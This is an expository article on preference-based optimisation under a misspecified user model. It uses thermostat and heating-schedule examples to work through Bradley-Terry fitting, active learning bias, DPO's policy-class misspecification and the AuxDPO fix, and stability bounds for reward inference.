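# Preference-based optimisation when the assumed model of the user is wrong

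## How preference-based optimisation works and where it assumes a model of the user

Preference-based optimisation is a family of methods for tuning a system to a person by repeatedly asking which of two options they prefer. Engineers use it when a goal is easy to recognise but hard to write down. For example, nobody has a formula for the comfort of a car ride, but a passenger can easily tell which of two suspension settings felt better (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*). Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, tuned three robotics platforms from a user's comparisons. They also let the user report crashes, since crashing a quadcopter wastes time and wears out parts. Developers of chat assistants similarly ask people which of two candidate replies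 they prefer.

Preference-based optimisation asks people to compare options instead of giving each one a mark out of ten. The usual reason, given in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), is that people judge single items badly and their scales drift. A comparison is easier to make, but it yields at most one bit of information. To recommend a setting from a series of comparisons, a system needs assumptions about what the person perceives, what they want and how they answer. Together these assumptions form its user model. The model is misspecified when no values of its parameters reproduce the real person's behaviour.

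### One loop, with a thermostat

Suppose a home thermostat runs from 10 to 25 °C, and a system has to find the temperature the owner likes best. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) uses home temperature as its running example and calls the owner Alice. The system assumes that every temperature x has a hidden score u(x), called its utility, and that Alice tends to pick the option with the higher score.

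Each round begins with a duel, a question in which the system proposes two temperatures, say 19 and 22 degrees. Alice tries both and picks 19. The system stores her answer and raises its estimate of her utility for 19 relative to 22. A formula called the acquisition rule then selects the next pair, perhaps 17 and 19, and a new round begins. When Alice runs out of patience, the system sets the dial to the temperature with the highest estimated utility.

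*Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) gave this kind of search its name. The search is Bayesian because the system holds a probability distribution over possible utilities and updates it after every duel.

### From two scores to an answer

Alice will not pick the better temperature every time. The update therefore needs a link function, an assumed curve that turns a difference in utility into a probability of choosing one option. The commonest curve is logistic:

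P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = u(A) − u(B)

If 19 degrees has a utility of 1.2 and 22 degrees has a utility of 0.4, the difference d is 0.8. The formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69, so Alice should pick 19 degrees in about 69 duels out of 100. Adding ten to both utilities doesn't change this result, because the formula uses only their difference. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley-Terry model.

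The main rival is the probit formula, and it comes with a story. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, suppose that at the moment of choice each utility gets a random nudge from a bell curve with standard deviation s, and that the person picks whichever option then has the higher score. Two independent nudges give the difference a standard deviation of √2·s, so

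P(A over B) = Φ(d / (√2·s))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With d = 0.8 and s = 1 the probability is 0.71. For a steadier Alice, with s = 0.5, it is 0.87. As Benavoli and Azzimonti note, the logistic curve follows from the same story if the nudges come from a differently shaped distribution, the Gumbel. In the middle of the range the two formulas are hard to tell apart. Both commit the designer to a good deal: the nudges have to be independent from one duel to the next, and their size cannot depend on which pair is on offer.

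### The estimate of utility

The logistic and probit formulas require utility scores, which the system does not have at the start. Preferential Bayesian optimisation usually estimates them with a Gaussian process, which can be pictured as a huge collection of weighted curves, each a candidate for Alice's utility across the whole dial. Before the first duel, the collection contains smooth curves of every shape. After each duel, the system uses the logistic or probit formula to calculate how probable each curve made Alice's answer, and raises or lowers the curve's weight accordingly. A curve that puts 22 degrees far above 19 loses most of its weight when Alice picks 19 over 22. The weighted average of the curves is the estimate of her utility, and their spread at each temperature is the uncertainty.

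Smoothness makes this efficient. A function called the kernel sets in advance how strongly the utilities of two settings are correlated. For the thermostat, Benavoli and Azzimonti use a kernel in which the correlation between temperatures x and x′ is exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)), with ℓ at 1.5 degrees. The correlation is then 0.80 between 19 and 20 degrees and 0.0003 between 19 and 25, so what the system learns about 19 degrees helps it considerably in estimating the utility of 20 but is almost no help for 25.

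In the example, Alice answers 19 duels, none of which involves 18 degrees, and the curves remain split over whether she prefers 20 to 18. After 40 duels, none of which compares 20 with 18 directly, nearly all the weight lies on curves that put 20 higher. Alice never makes a mistake, so a real household would need more duels.

The prediction for a new pair is uncertain because of both the random nudges and the spread of the curves, and Chu and Ghahramani's formula adds the variances from the two sources. If s is 1, the nudges to the two options contribute a variance of 2. If the average curve is 0.8 higher at 19 degrees than at 22, the predicted probability that the user prefers 19 would be 0.71 with the nudges alone. If the variance of the difference across the curves is also 2, the total variance is 4 and the probability falls to Φ(0.8/2), or 0.66. Further duels reduce the spread of the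 curves but not the size of the nudges.

The acquisition rule has to distinguish randomness in the user's answers from uncertainty about how likely each answer is. González and colleagues show that choosing the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict fails to do this. If Alice likes 19 and 20 degrees equally, her answer stays a coin flip however often she is asked, so the rule keeps choosing that pair. Their pure-exploration rule instead uses the uncertainty about the probability itself, which shrinks as answers come in. They also propose duelling Thompson sampling, which draws one candidate function at random and takes the setting that does best under it as the first option. Cercola and colleagues choose the second option partly for how strong it is and partly for how uncertain the comparison would be. Weighting the two equally required the fewest questions in their two-dimensional test.

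Another reason to prefer some duels to others is that the logistic curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. In *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) calculate that, for utilities between −5 and 5, the slope is more than 5,000 times smaller at the widest gap than at zero. A duel between a lovely temperature and a dreadful one gives almost no information about how far apart they are, so their algorithm moves gradually towards close pairs, which are also the pairs that people have to think hardest about.

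### The same formula in language models

Developers of language models use the same likelihood. The options are two replies, y1 and y2, to a prompt x, and utility is called reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a neural network r replaces the Gaussian process. Developers adjust its weights so that the logistic function of r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) predicts the human choices as well as possible, and then train the language model to produce replies with high reward. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) points out that this method still keeps the Bradley-Terry link between choices and reward differences.

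Researchers moved to neural networks largely because the computation a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of duels. In a ten-dimensional test by Cercola and colleagues, the Gaussian-process search ran out of memory after 650 queries, while their neural version completed all 4,000. However, standard reward training produces a single reward function with no estimate of its uncertainty, so Cercola and colleagues added one.

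### Four places where a user model enters

The forward model predicts what a person will perceive from a given stimulus. A retinal implant needs one because its designers must predict what the wearer sees when the electrodes fire. A thermostat can do without one, because the search runs over dial settings and Alice reports what she feels. Suppose its designers added one anyway, to convert the dial setting into the temperature at Alice's chair, but forgot the draught from the window. The system would record Alice's answer about 18 degrees as an answer about 20, and carry the mistake into every other room. Interface designers use a similar kind of model that predicts performance instead of perception. Fitts' law, for instance, uses a target's distance and width to predict how long a hand needs to reach it. Liao, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors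 Learned from User Models*, warn that most such models capture only the behaviour of a population, so their predictions can be far off for any one person.

The next assumption is about the utility, meaning what the person cares about and how those concerns combine. Suppose one heating schedule scores 0.9 for comfort and 0.3 for economy, and another scores 0.55 for both. Someone who adds up the scores prefers the first, by 1.2 to 1.1, while someone who judges a schedule by its lowest score prefers the second. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) includes a test of this kind of mismatch, in which the optimiser assumes a Chebyshev utility, based on the worst weighted shortfall, but the simulated user answers from a weighted sum. People may also change their objective during a session, as Ou and colleagues point out, whereas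 preferential Bayesian optimisation assumes one fixed function.

Even if the utility is right, the choice rule, which turns utility into an answer mainly through the link function, may be wrong. Xing's example is limited attention. One chatbot reply may be much better than another, but only because the other contains a subtle mistake that a hurried reader misses. Xing writes the log-odds of the choice, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), as η + β·d, where d is the utility difference, β measures attention, and η is a pull towards some default, such as a familiar format. With d = 2, β = 1 and no default, the reader picks the better reply 88% of the time. With β = 0.1, this falls to 55%. A Bradley-Terry fit converts that 55% into a utility difference of 0.2, so a comparison that Xing calls "hard because hidden" is modelled as "hard because close", as if the two replies were almost equally good.

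A user may also have no answer. Ou and colleagues (2022) compared nine optimisers, of which one allowed for indifference and none allowed for undecided users.

Finally, a simulated user is a program that answers in a person's place while developers train or test the system. Alice is one, since Benavoli and Azzimonti drew her utility curve and derived her answers from it. Liao and colleagues trained an optimiser for a virtual-reality keyboard on synthetic users, generated by sampling the parameters of established models, including Fitts' law and a model of typing errors. However large such a population is, every member obeys the same equations. A real person whose arm sags after ten minutes of typing in mid-air may resemble none of them. Liao and colleagues anticipated this problem and added a detector for users unlike the synthetic ones.

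The worst mistake with a simulated user is to build it from the optimiser's own assumptions. If both use the same logistic curve, testing one against the other cannot reveal that people follow a different curve. Kayal and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic test functions closely match the assumptions of their proofs, and they also ran a test on Yelp reviews. For chat assistants, the simulated user is often itself a language model.

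### Noise and misspecification

Response noise is random inconsistency. Alice, who picks 19 degrees over 22 with probability 0.69, will sometimes pick 22 for no reason that any model could capture. In ten answers, the share for 19 may easily be 0.5 or 0.8, but in 1,000 it will usually be within 0.03 of 0.69. Collecting more answers therefore overcomes the noise, though it can take many. By Xing's bound, the number needed to tell which of two options is better grows with the inverse square of their utility difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number of answers.

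A systematic departure does not average out. Suppose Alice usually prefers the warmer of two temperatures when they are two degrees apart, because she likes warmth, but the cooler one when they are four degrees apart, because she starts to think of the heating bill. She then prefers 19 to 17, 21 to 19, and 17 to 21, each with probability 0.7. No three scores can produce this, because 19 would have to score higher than 17, 21 higher than 19, and 17 higher than 21. If the three duels come up equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three temperatures the same score and predicts 50% every time. Going from 30 duels to 30,000 reduces the uncertainty around those scores but leaves the prediction wrong for every pair.

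Worse, the result looks like noise, as if Alice were indifferent and answered at random. Ou and colleagues object that researchers often assume reversed choices are noise without examining what the person was doing.

The standard measure of how wrong such a fit is, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, captures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. If the real probabilities of two outcomes are p and 1 − p, and the model's are q and 1 − q, it is

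D = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For Alice, p is 0.7, and for the fitted model, q is 0.5. The terms are 0.7 × ln 1.4 = 0.236 and 0.3 × ln 0.6 = −0.153, so D is about 0.082. D is zero only when q = 0.7. A model with q = 0.95 favours the right option but assigns it far too much probability, which raises D to 0.32. The divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the 0.7 and the 0.5 changes it to 0.087.

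KL divergence also explains why more data does not help. Fitting a choice model means finding the parameters that maximise the average log probability of the recorded answers. As duels accumulate, that average approaches a fixed number minus the KL divergence between the real choice probabilities and the model's. The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) use this argument to show that the estimate converges to the member of the model family with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If the family contains the person's real behaviour, the smallest divergence is zero, and the fitted model converges to that behaviour as duels accumulate. For Alice and her heating bill, the smallest divergence is 0.082 per duel, and further duels cannot lower it.

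Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the counterpart for Bradley-Terry training. If some set of scores can express the real preference probabilities, the ideal fit recovers them. Otherwise, it gives the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest KL divergence from those probabilities, averaged over the pairs in the data, so the result depends partly on which pairs the system asked about.

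## Theory: what the updates converge to when the choice model is wrong

Pukdee and colleagues give a formula that shows how the mix of pairs in the data decides which wrong model Bradley-Terry training ends at. Let q be the probability that the model gave to the option that won a duel. As duels accumulate, the average of −ln q, which training minimises, approaches

L = C + Σ w(i,j) · D(i,j)

The sum runs over all pairs of options. C comes from the randomness in the person's answers and does not depend on the scores. D(i,j) is the KL divergence between the real choice probabilities for a pair and the model's, and w(i,j) is that pair's share of the duels. The divergence for a pair that makes up 40% of the duels therefore gets four times the weight of the divergence for a pair that makes up 10%. If a pair never appears in a duel, the model's error on it has no effect on L.

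If the model can represent the person, the weights don't matter, because the right scores bring every D to zero at once. Pukdee and colleagues state the condition for representing the person in terms of odds, p/(1 − p). Every option must have a positive strength h such that the odds of i beating j equal h(i)/h(j). The odds of A beating C must therefore equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C.

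They also show that the condition holds if, for each prompt, the winning reply comes from one pool and the losing reply comes independently from another. A reply's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers. Conversely, any preferences that meet the condition could have come from two such pools. Developers who create winning replies by editing the losing ones break the independence, so they have some reason to doubt the Bradley-Terry model.

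A simulation in the same paper shows that learned scores can converge to the best-fitting ones while the predicted choice probabilities remain wrong. Pukdee and colleagues trained small neural networks on preferences that obeyed the Bradley-Terry model, and on a distorted version that did not obey it but had the same best-fitting scores. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the learned scores fell from about 0.25 to 0.10 or less in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points with the undistorted preferences, but only to 6.6 points with the distorted ones. The latter error was still falling slowly, so the permanent part of it is somewhat smaller than 6.6 points.

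### One person, two possible favourites

Suppose someone repeatedly compares three heating schedules in pairs. A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 90%, and A beats C in 55%. A looks like the favourite because it beats both rivals. The Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce these figures. The odds are 1.5 for A over B and 9 for B over C, and under the model the odds of A over C must be their product, 13.5, so A would have to beat C 93% of the time.

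This person could choose schedule A over B 60% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 55%, and still be perfectly consistent on any given day. They might rank the schedules A > B > C on half of all days, B > C > A on 35%, C > A > B on 10% and B > A > C on the remaining 5%. The system doesn't know which sort of day it is. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls a factor that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". The paper uses the same idea to describe irrational choices and data pooled from people who disagree.

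To find the best-fitting scores, set the derivative of L with respect to each score to zero. If q(i,j) is the model's probability that i beats j and p(i,j) is the real one, this gives one equation for each option i:

Σ w(i,j) · p(i,j) = Σ w(i,j) · q(i,j), summed over the rivals j

In other words, the fitted model must expect each option to win exactly as often as it really does. With one duel per pair, the real expected wins are

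A: 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15
B: 0.40 + 0.90 = 1.30
C: 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55

The fit must give B a higher score than A. If A's score were at least as high as B's, A would have at least an even chance against B, and at least as good a chance against C as B has. A's expected wins under the model would then be at least equal to B's, but the equations require 1.15 for A and 1.30 for B.

Solving the equations numerically puts B 0.22 above A and 1.08 above C. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 45% of the time, B beats C 75% and A beats C 70%. Each prediction is off by 15 percentage points, and the model wrongly predicts that B beats A more often than not.

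Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when every pair is equally likely to be compared, Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their average win rate against the others, known in voting theory as the Borda count. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the same result for leaderboards that rank AI models from users' votes. They warn that it may fail when some pairs are compared more often than others.

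It does fail here. Let A and B meet k times for every one duel of each other pair, and subtract B's equation from A's. The difference in real wins is

(0.6k + 0.55) − (0.4k + 0.9) = 0.2k − 0.35

and the difference in fitted wins is

k · [q(A,B) − q(B,A)] + [q(A,C) − q(B,C)]

Both brackets are positive if A has the higher score and negative if B does. A therefore outranks B exactly when 0.2k > 0.35, or k > 1.75. C wins too rarely to come first at any k. With k = 3, the model gives A a 54% chance against B.

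The person is the same in both cases and the number of answers is unlimited, so only the questionnaire differs. Either favourite can be defended. A is the top choice on half of all days but the worst on 35% of them, whereas B is the worst on only 10%, and a designer might reasonably want the schedule that is rarely the worst. But that is a decision about what the heating is for, and it is odd to let it depend on how often the questionnaire happened to compare A with B.

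### When the system picks its own questions

So far the mix of duels has not depended on the fit. In preferential Bayesian optimisation, the acquisition rule uses the current fit to choose the duels. If the user model is wrong, the wrong fit influences the choice of duels, and their mix sets the weights used in the next fit.

Suppose the system always pits the current favourite against the other two schedules in turn. It starts from equal numbers of duels for each pair, so B leads. The system asks about B against A and B against C until the A-B duels lift A into the lead, and then it switches to A against B and A against C. A beats C only 55% of the time, less often than the model predicts, so these duels soon drop A behind B again, and the lead changes many times. But half of the new duels are between A and B whichever of them leads, and once A-B duels make up nearly half of all the data,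 A stays in the lead however the rest are divided. This takes over 1,000 more duels if the search starts with 100 duels of each pair and the answers come in exactly the expected proportions. From then on the system never asks about B against C, and the earlier B-C duels become a negligible share of the data.

With almost all the weight on A-B and A-C duels, the model can fit both nearly perfectly by placing A 0.41 above B and 0.20 above C. But this places C 0.20 above B, so the model predicts that C beats B 55% of the time, when B actually beats C 90% of the time. The earlier B-C duels contradict this prediction, but duels involving A now far outnumber them. The system adds no more B-C duels because neither option is the favourite. If A became unavailable, the system would recommend C instead of B. The same rule for choosing duels would have been harmless if the person's choices had fitted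 the Bradley-Terry model, because the odds for B against C would have followed from the other two pairs.

Economists call this kind of resting point a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The learner acts on its beliefs, and those beliefs are the best fit, in KL divergence, to the data its actions produce. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), which introduced the idea, points out that the beliefs of a learner with a wrong model can remain wrong, and depend on its actions, even if it never stops experimenting. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, the long-run action frequencies of a Bayesian learner with two possible actions converge to such an equilibrium. The theorem does not carry over directly to duels, because that learner picks the action that looks best at the moment, whereas many acquisition rules pick the question expected to be most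 informative.

The heating example also shows that self-chosen questions are not always worse. Equal questioning put B first, while concentrating on the favourite put A first, which is right if the top option should be the one that beats every rival. But concentrating on the favourite also ruined the ranking of the other two. Which outcome is worse depends on what the system will use the fit for.

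### Active learning bias

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied this problem for systems that choose each question to yield as much information as possible about the model's parameters. Their definitions start from a target distribution, the mix of questions on which the predictions will matter later. The best-fitting model is the one with the lowest expected loss over that mix. The degree of misspecification is the average KL divergence, over the same mix, between the real behaviour and the best-fitting model. Active learning bias is the extra loss that comes from choosing questions adaptively:

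bias = (expected loss after adaptive questioning) / (expected loss of the best-fitting model) − 1

A bias of 0.1 means 10% more loss than necessary. Questions drawn at random from the target distribution lead to the best-fitting model in the long run, so their bias goes to zero.

When the model is wrong, choosing the most informative measurements can bias the fit. Suppose the truth is y = x² for x between 0 and 1, and the model is a straight line. Measurements at the two ends determine the line's slope most precisely, so an adaptive method measures at 0 and 1 and fits y = x, which has a mean squared error of 1/30 over the whole range. Evenly spread measurements give y = x − 1/6, with an error of 1/180, which is one-sixth as large. Taking more measurements at 0 and 1 reduces the estimated uncertainty without correcting the line.

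Sloman and colleagues ran a noisier version of this, with x between 0 and 100 and 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 measurements each. When the model could represent the curve, adaptive measurement reached the same accuracy as random measurement, but faster. When the model was a straight line and the truth was a quadratic curve, adaptive measurement gave worse predictions than random measurement. The bias also grew with the degree of misspecification. In this kind of regression, the choice of measuring points does not depend on earlier results, so unrepresentative measuring points and a wrong model are enough to cause the harm without a feedback loop.

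Their second experiment was about preferences. A simulated user chose between a gamble and nothing, where the gamble won an amount G with probability p and otherwise lost an amount K. The system assumed expected utility theory, in which the value of the gamble is

V = p·G^α − (1 − p)·K^α

with one unknown, α, and a logistic link from V to the probability of accepting. Some simulated users followed this formula. Others followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes human gambling better. It distorts the probabilities and multiplies losses by a loss-aversion factor, which Sloman and colleagues drew between 1 and 2.

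A coin flip that wins $10 or loses $8 has a positive V under the assumed formula for any α above zero, so the system expects the user to accept more often than not. A user with a loss-aversion factor of 1.5 and an α no greater than 1 will usually refuse. The system comes closest to matching these refusals with an α near zero, where it predicts about a 50% chance of acceptance. But at α = 0 the amounts drop out of the formula, so the system would also predict 50% for a coin flip that wins $100 or loses $1. Asking too many questions about gambles with similar wins and losses can therefore worsen the predictions for gambles where the two differ widely.

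The system could ask about any of 200 gambles, and Sloman and colleagues judged it by its predictions for all 200, averaged over 1,000 simulations of 100 questions each. When users followed expected utility theory, adaptive questioning again learned faster than random questioning and reached the same final loss. When users followed prospect theory, its final loss was systematically higher than that of random questioning. More misspecification generally meant more bias, although the relationship was looser than in the regressions.

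Assuming that the answers are noisier than they really are reduced the bias in both settings. In the regressions, raising the assumed standard deviation of the noise from 100 to 1,000 removed the bias. This could be because a model that assumes more noise asks different questions, or because it makes vaguer predictions, which overlap more with the truth. To separate the two effects, Sloman and colleagues gave this model the questions chosen by the model that assumed less noise. The bias fell by almost the same amount, so nearly all the benefit came from the vaguer predictions. However, the system learns less from each answer when it assumes more noise.

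Adaptive questioning is thus a poor choice when the model cannot fit the person, overstates how reliable their answers are, and leads to questions unlike those that matter in use. If the model is right, adaptive questioning simply saves time. The evidence comes from simulations in which the goal was to predict every answer. A system that only has to find one good setting may still succeed despite poor predictions about other settings, as the heating example showed.

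### Unrepresentative data are not the whole problem

It would be natural to conclude that the remedy is to keep the questions representative. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, show that this is incomplete. They split the mean squared error on the target distribution into three parts. Write f* for the truth, f̄ for the best-fitting model and f̂ for the model that the system actually learned:

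error = average of (f̄ − f*)² + average of (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 · average of (f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

The first term is the misspecification, which no amount of data can remove. The second is the estimation error, the distance between what the system learned and the best it could have learned. The third is the product of the two errors, which is positive if they tend to reinforce each other and negative if they partly cancel. For the line fitted to x², the terms are 1/180, 1/36 and 0, which add up to the 1/30 found above. The product always averages to zero in ordinary linear regression, so earlier work had left it out. In nonlinear models it can be positive or negative.

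Tang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error, which has roughly the form

error ≤ R · (M² + K/n − a·S)

R is the largest ratio between how often a question comes up in use and how often it came up in training. If a type of question makes up 10% of use but only 1% of the training data, R is at least 10. M is the largest gap between the best-fitting model and the truth, n is the number of observations, and K depends mainly on the size of the model class. S measures how far the training data push the estimate against the misspecification, and a is a positive constant. More data shrink only K/n, but unrepresentative data multiply every term, including M², so a modest misspecification can turn into a large error.

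They built two acquisition rules from this. One multiplies the expected information from a question by a factor that is larger for questions that bring the training data closer to the target distribution. The other, called R-IDeA, adds a factor for cancelling errors. Because f̄ is unknown, R-IDeA trains a second model to fit the data but differ from the current one, and it favours questions on which the two differ most.

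They compared these rules with random selection and with the standard information-seeking rule in three simulated tasks: fitting a line to a quadratic curve, locating sound sources, and choosing when to take blood samples after a drug dose. With a misspecified model, R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three. In the sound and drug tasks it also had the least representative data of the four methods, so representativeness cannot explain its success there.

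Tang and colleagues explain the gain by cancelling errors, which is plausible for those two tasks but not for the straight-line task. The product term there is zero by construction, so the gain must have come from a smaller estimation error. The rule also has settings that users must tune by hand, and none of the three tasks involved people choosing between options.

The expected advantage of adaptive questioning may be small for language models to begin with. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with actively selected ones in online direct preference optimisation, where the model being trained keeps producing new replies and another model judges them. The active method chose the prompts on which the trained model was most uncertain, then the pairs of replies with the largest difference in implied reward. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the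 active method did no better than random selection under one judge and worse under two others. It also took about 20 times as long per update.

Active selection did help a fragile model, Gemma-2B. Some of the random runs collapsed, lowering general benchmark accuracy by almost 10 points on average with one judge. The active runs held steady. Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's own replies are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. They did not test whether the choice model was wrong, so their result is no evidence for active learning bias. It does suggest that where the bias occurs, active selection may bring little gain to offset it.

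### Direct preference optimisation can fail with a correct user model

In all the cases so far, the model of the person or of the data was too simple. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, found that the same weighted fit can cause problems even when people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Here the misspecified part is the policy class, the set of probability distributions over replies that the language model's parameters can produce.

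Direct preference optimisation treats the language model itself as a reward model, by defining the implicit reward of a reply as

β · ln(new probability of the reply / original probability of the reply)

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. It then fits these implicit rewards to the duels with the logistic formula. If the language model could assign any probability to any reply, the implicit rewards could match any true rewards. Real language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible combinations of prompt and reply. Gopalan and colleagues prove that training then selects the policy whose implicit rewards minimise the KL divergence from the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by its number of duels. This is the same kind of sum as in Pukdee and colleagues' result, but it now runs over the rewards that the policy class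 can express.

Their example has one prompt and three replies, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the replies probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. θ starts at 0, so each reply has a probability of one third and the expected reward is 2. Lowering θ makes reply 2, the best reply, more likely and reply 1 less likely, so θ should go down.

Suppose almost all the duels are between replies 1 and 3. Their true rewards differ by 1, so people prefer reply 1 in 73% of these duels. The difference between their implicit rewards is βθ, so training raises θ towards the best fit, θ = 1/β. Gopalan and colleagues analyse large values of β, which keep the policy close to where it started, but the effect is easier to see with β = 1. The probabilities of the three replies become 67%, 9% and 24%, and the expected reward falls from 2 to 1.85. Reply 2, the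 best reply, is now the least likely, even though the duels provided almost no evidence against it.

More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons, answered exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback would work here. It first learns the rewards, correctly in this case, and then searches for the policy that best balances reward against closeness to the starting point. With β = 1, it would set θ to about −1 and raise the expected reward to 2.42.

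At θ = 0, each duel between replies 1 and 3 pulls θ upwards with a force of 0.23, the gap between 73% and 50%. Each duel between 1 and 2 pulls it downwards with a force of 0.46, twice as much, because θ moves those two replies in opposite directions. Each duel between 2 and 3 pulls it downwards with a force of 0.38. If the other two pairs are equally common, θ goes the wrong way once duels between 1 and 3 are more than about 3.65 times as frequent as each of them. The heating schedules had a similar threshold, 1.75, but that one arose because no set of scores could describe the person. In this example the scores 2, 3 and 1 describe people perfectly, and a policy with one more free parameter could express them whatever the mix of duels.

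Separately, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that, for model classes like neural networks, a logistic loss close to the minimum does not guarantee that the model ranks replies correctly unless training also enforces a margin between the replies' scores.

### How AuxDPO repairs the policy class

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an auxiliary number δ to the implicit reward of each reply during training. Without restrictions, these numbers could account for all the preferences and leave the language model unchanged. AuxDPO therefore allows only values of δ that would not change the policy that conventional reinforcement learning would choose, at least for small changes from the starting point.

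In the three-reply example, this means replies 1 and 2 must share a δ, because θ responds only to the difference between their rewards. Subtracting 1 from every true reward changes no choice probability and leaves targets of 1, 2 and 0. The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a shared constant. Setting βθ = −0.5 and giving replies 1 and 2 a δ of 1.5 matches all three targets exactly. Every KL term is then zero, so the number of duels for each pair no longer matters, and θ moves in the right direction.

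AuxDPO matches conventional training only approximately when β is small. With β = 1, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5 and an expected reward of 2.20, while conventional training gives −1 and 2.42. With β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050 and conventional training gives −0.053. This agrees with Gopalan and colleagues' guarantee that the error becomes as small as desired once β is large enough.

In practice, AuxDPO keeps one δ for each reply in the training data and uses a penalty to hold these numbers close to the allowed values. Gopalan and colleagues evaluated it on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the largest, Llama-3.1-8B, on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after direct preference optimisation and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

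On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model scores good replies above bad ones, ordinary direct preference optimisation reduced the smallest model's accuracy by 8% relative to its starting point, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. In one test of a 1-billion-parameter model, however, another method, IPO, beat AuxDPO. These results show that AuxDPO works better on real data, but not that it does so for the reason given in the three-reply example, because nobody knows the true rewards behind those datasets.

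AuxDPO also keeps the Bradley-Terry formula for converting rewards into choices, although its extra numbers let it represent any set of rewards. Trained on equal numbers of duels between the three heating schedules, it would still learn rewards that put B first.

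## Theory: how much a small error in the user model can cost

No user model is exact, so a designer needs to know whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct rewards. Most of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's rewards from what they do instead of from duels. For example, a system might infer from someone's driving how they weigh speed against comfort. Researchers describe the person's behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The user model links rewards to policies, usually by assuming that people take better actions more often.

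Two theoretical results seem to conflict. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny modelling error can be disastrous in contrived cases, but that its effect is bounded under conditions they consider mild. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the learned reward.

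### An almost perfect model and a badly wrong reward

Hong and colleagues describe the reward by a set of parameters θ. The system chooses the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under its user model. Their instability theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the position of a slider. For any user model, any record of actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model, measured in KL divergence, in every situation and for every reward. The recorded actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, yet the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible.

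Their example has a slider that runs from 0 to 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low settings, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The real person follows the model, except that if their θ is below 0.001, they are about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting inside a tiny window at the top. If the window is a trillionth of the slider's length, someone with θ near 0 chooses a setting in it about 6 times in 10,000, and the KL divergence from the model is only about 0.01. But if the only recorded choice is 1, the system infers a θ near 1 when the true value is near 0.

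Hong and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice. The quirk occurs exactly at the recorded action, which is not typical of the person. In a long record of the same person's choices, almost all would fall outside the window and indicate a low θ.

### A limit on the error

Their stability theorem puts a limit on the expected error:

average of (θ̂ − θ*)² ≤ (2/c) · (average KL divergence)

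Here θ* is the true reward parameter and θ̂ is the inferred one. The left side is an average over the datasets the person might produce. The right side compares the person's behaviour with the behaviour the model predicts under the true reward, averaged over the situations the person gets into.

The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. For both the real person and the model, the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. A curve that bends downwards everywhere cannot fall and then rise, so the slider quirk breaks the condition. As θ rises past 0.001, the probability of choosing the top setting suddenly drops by a factor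 of a billion and then climbs again.

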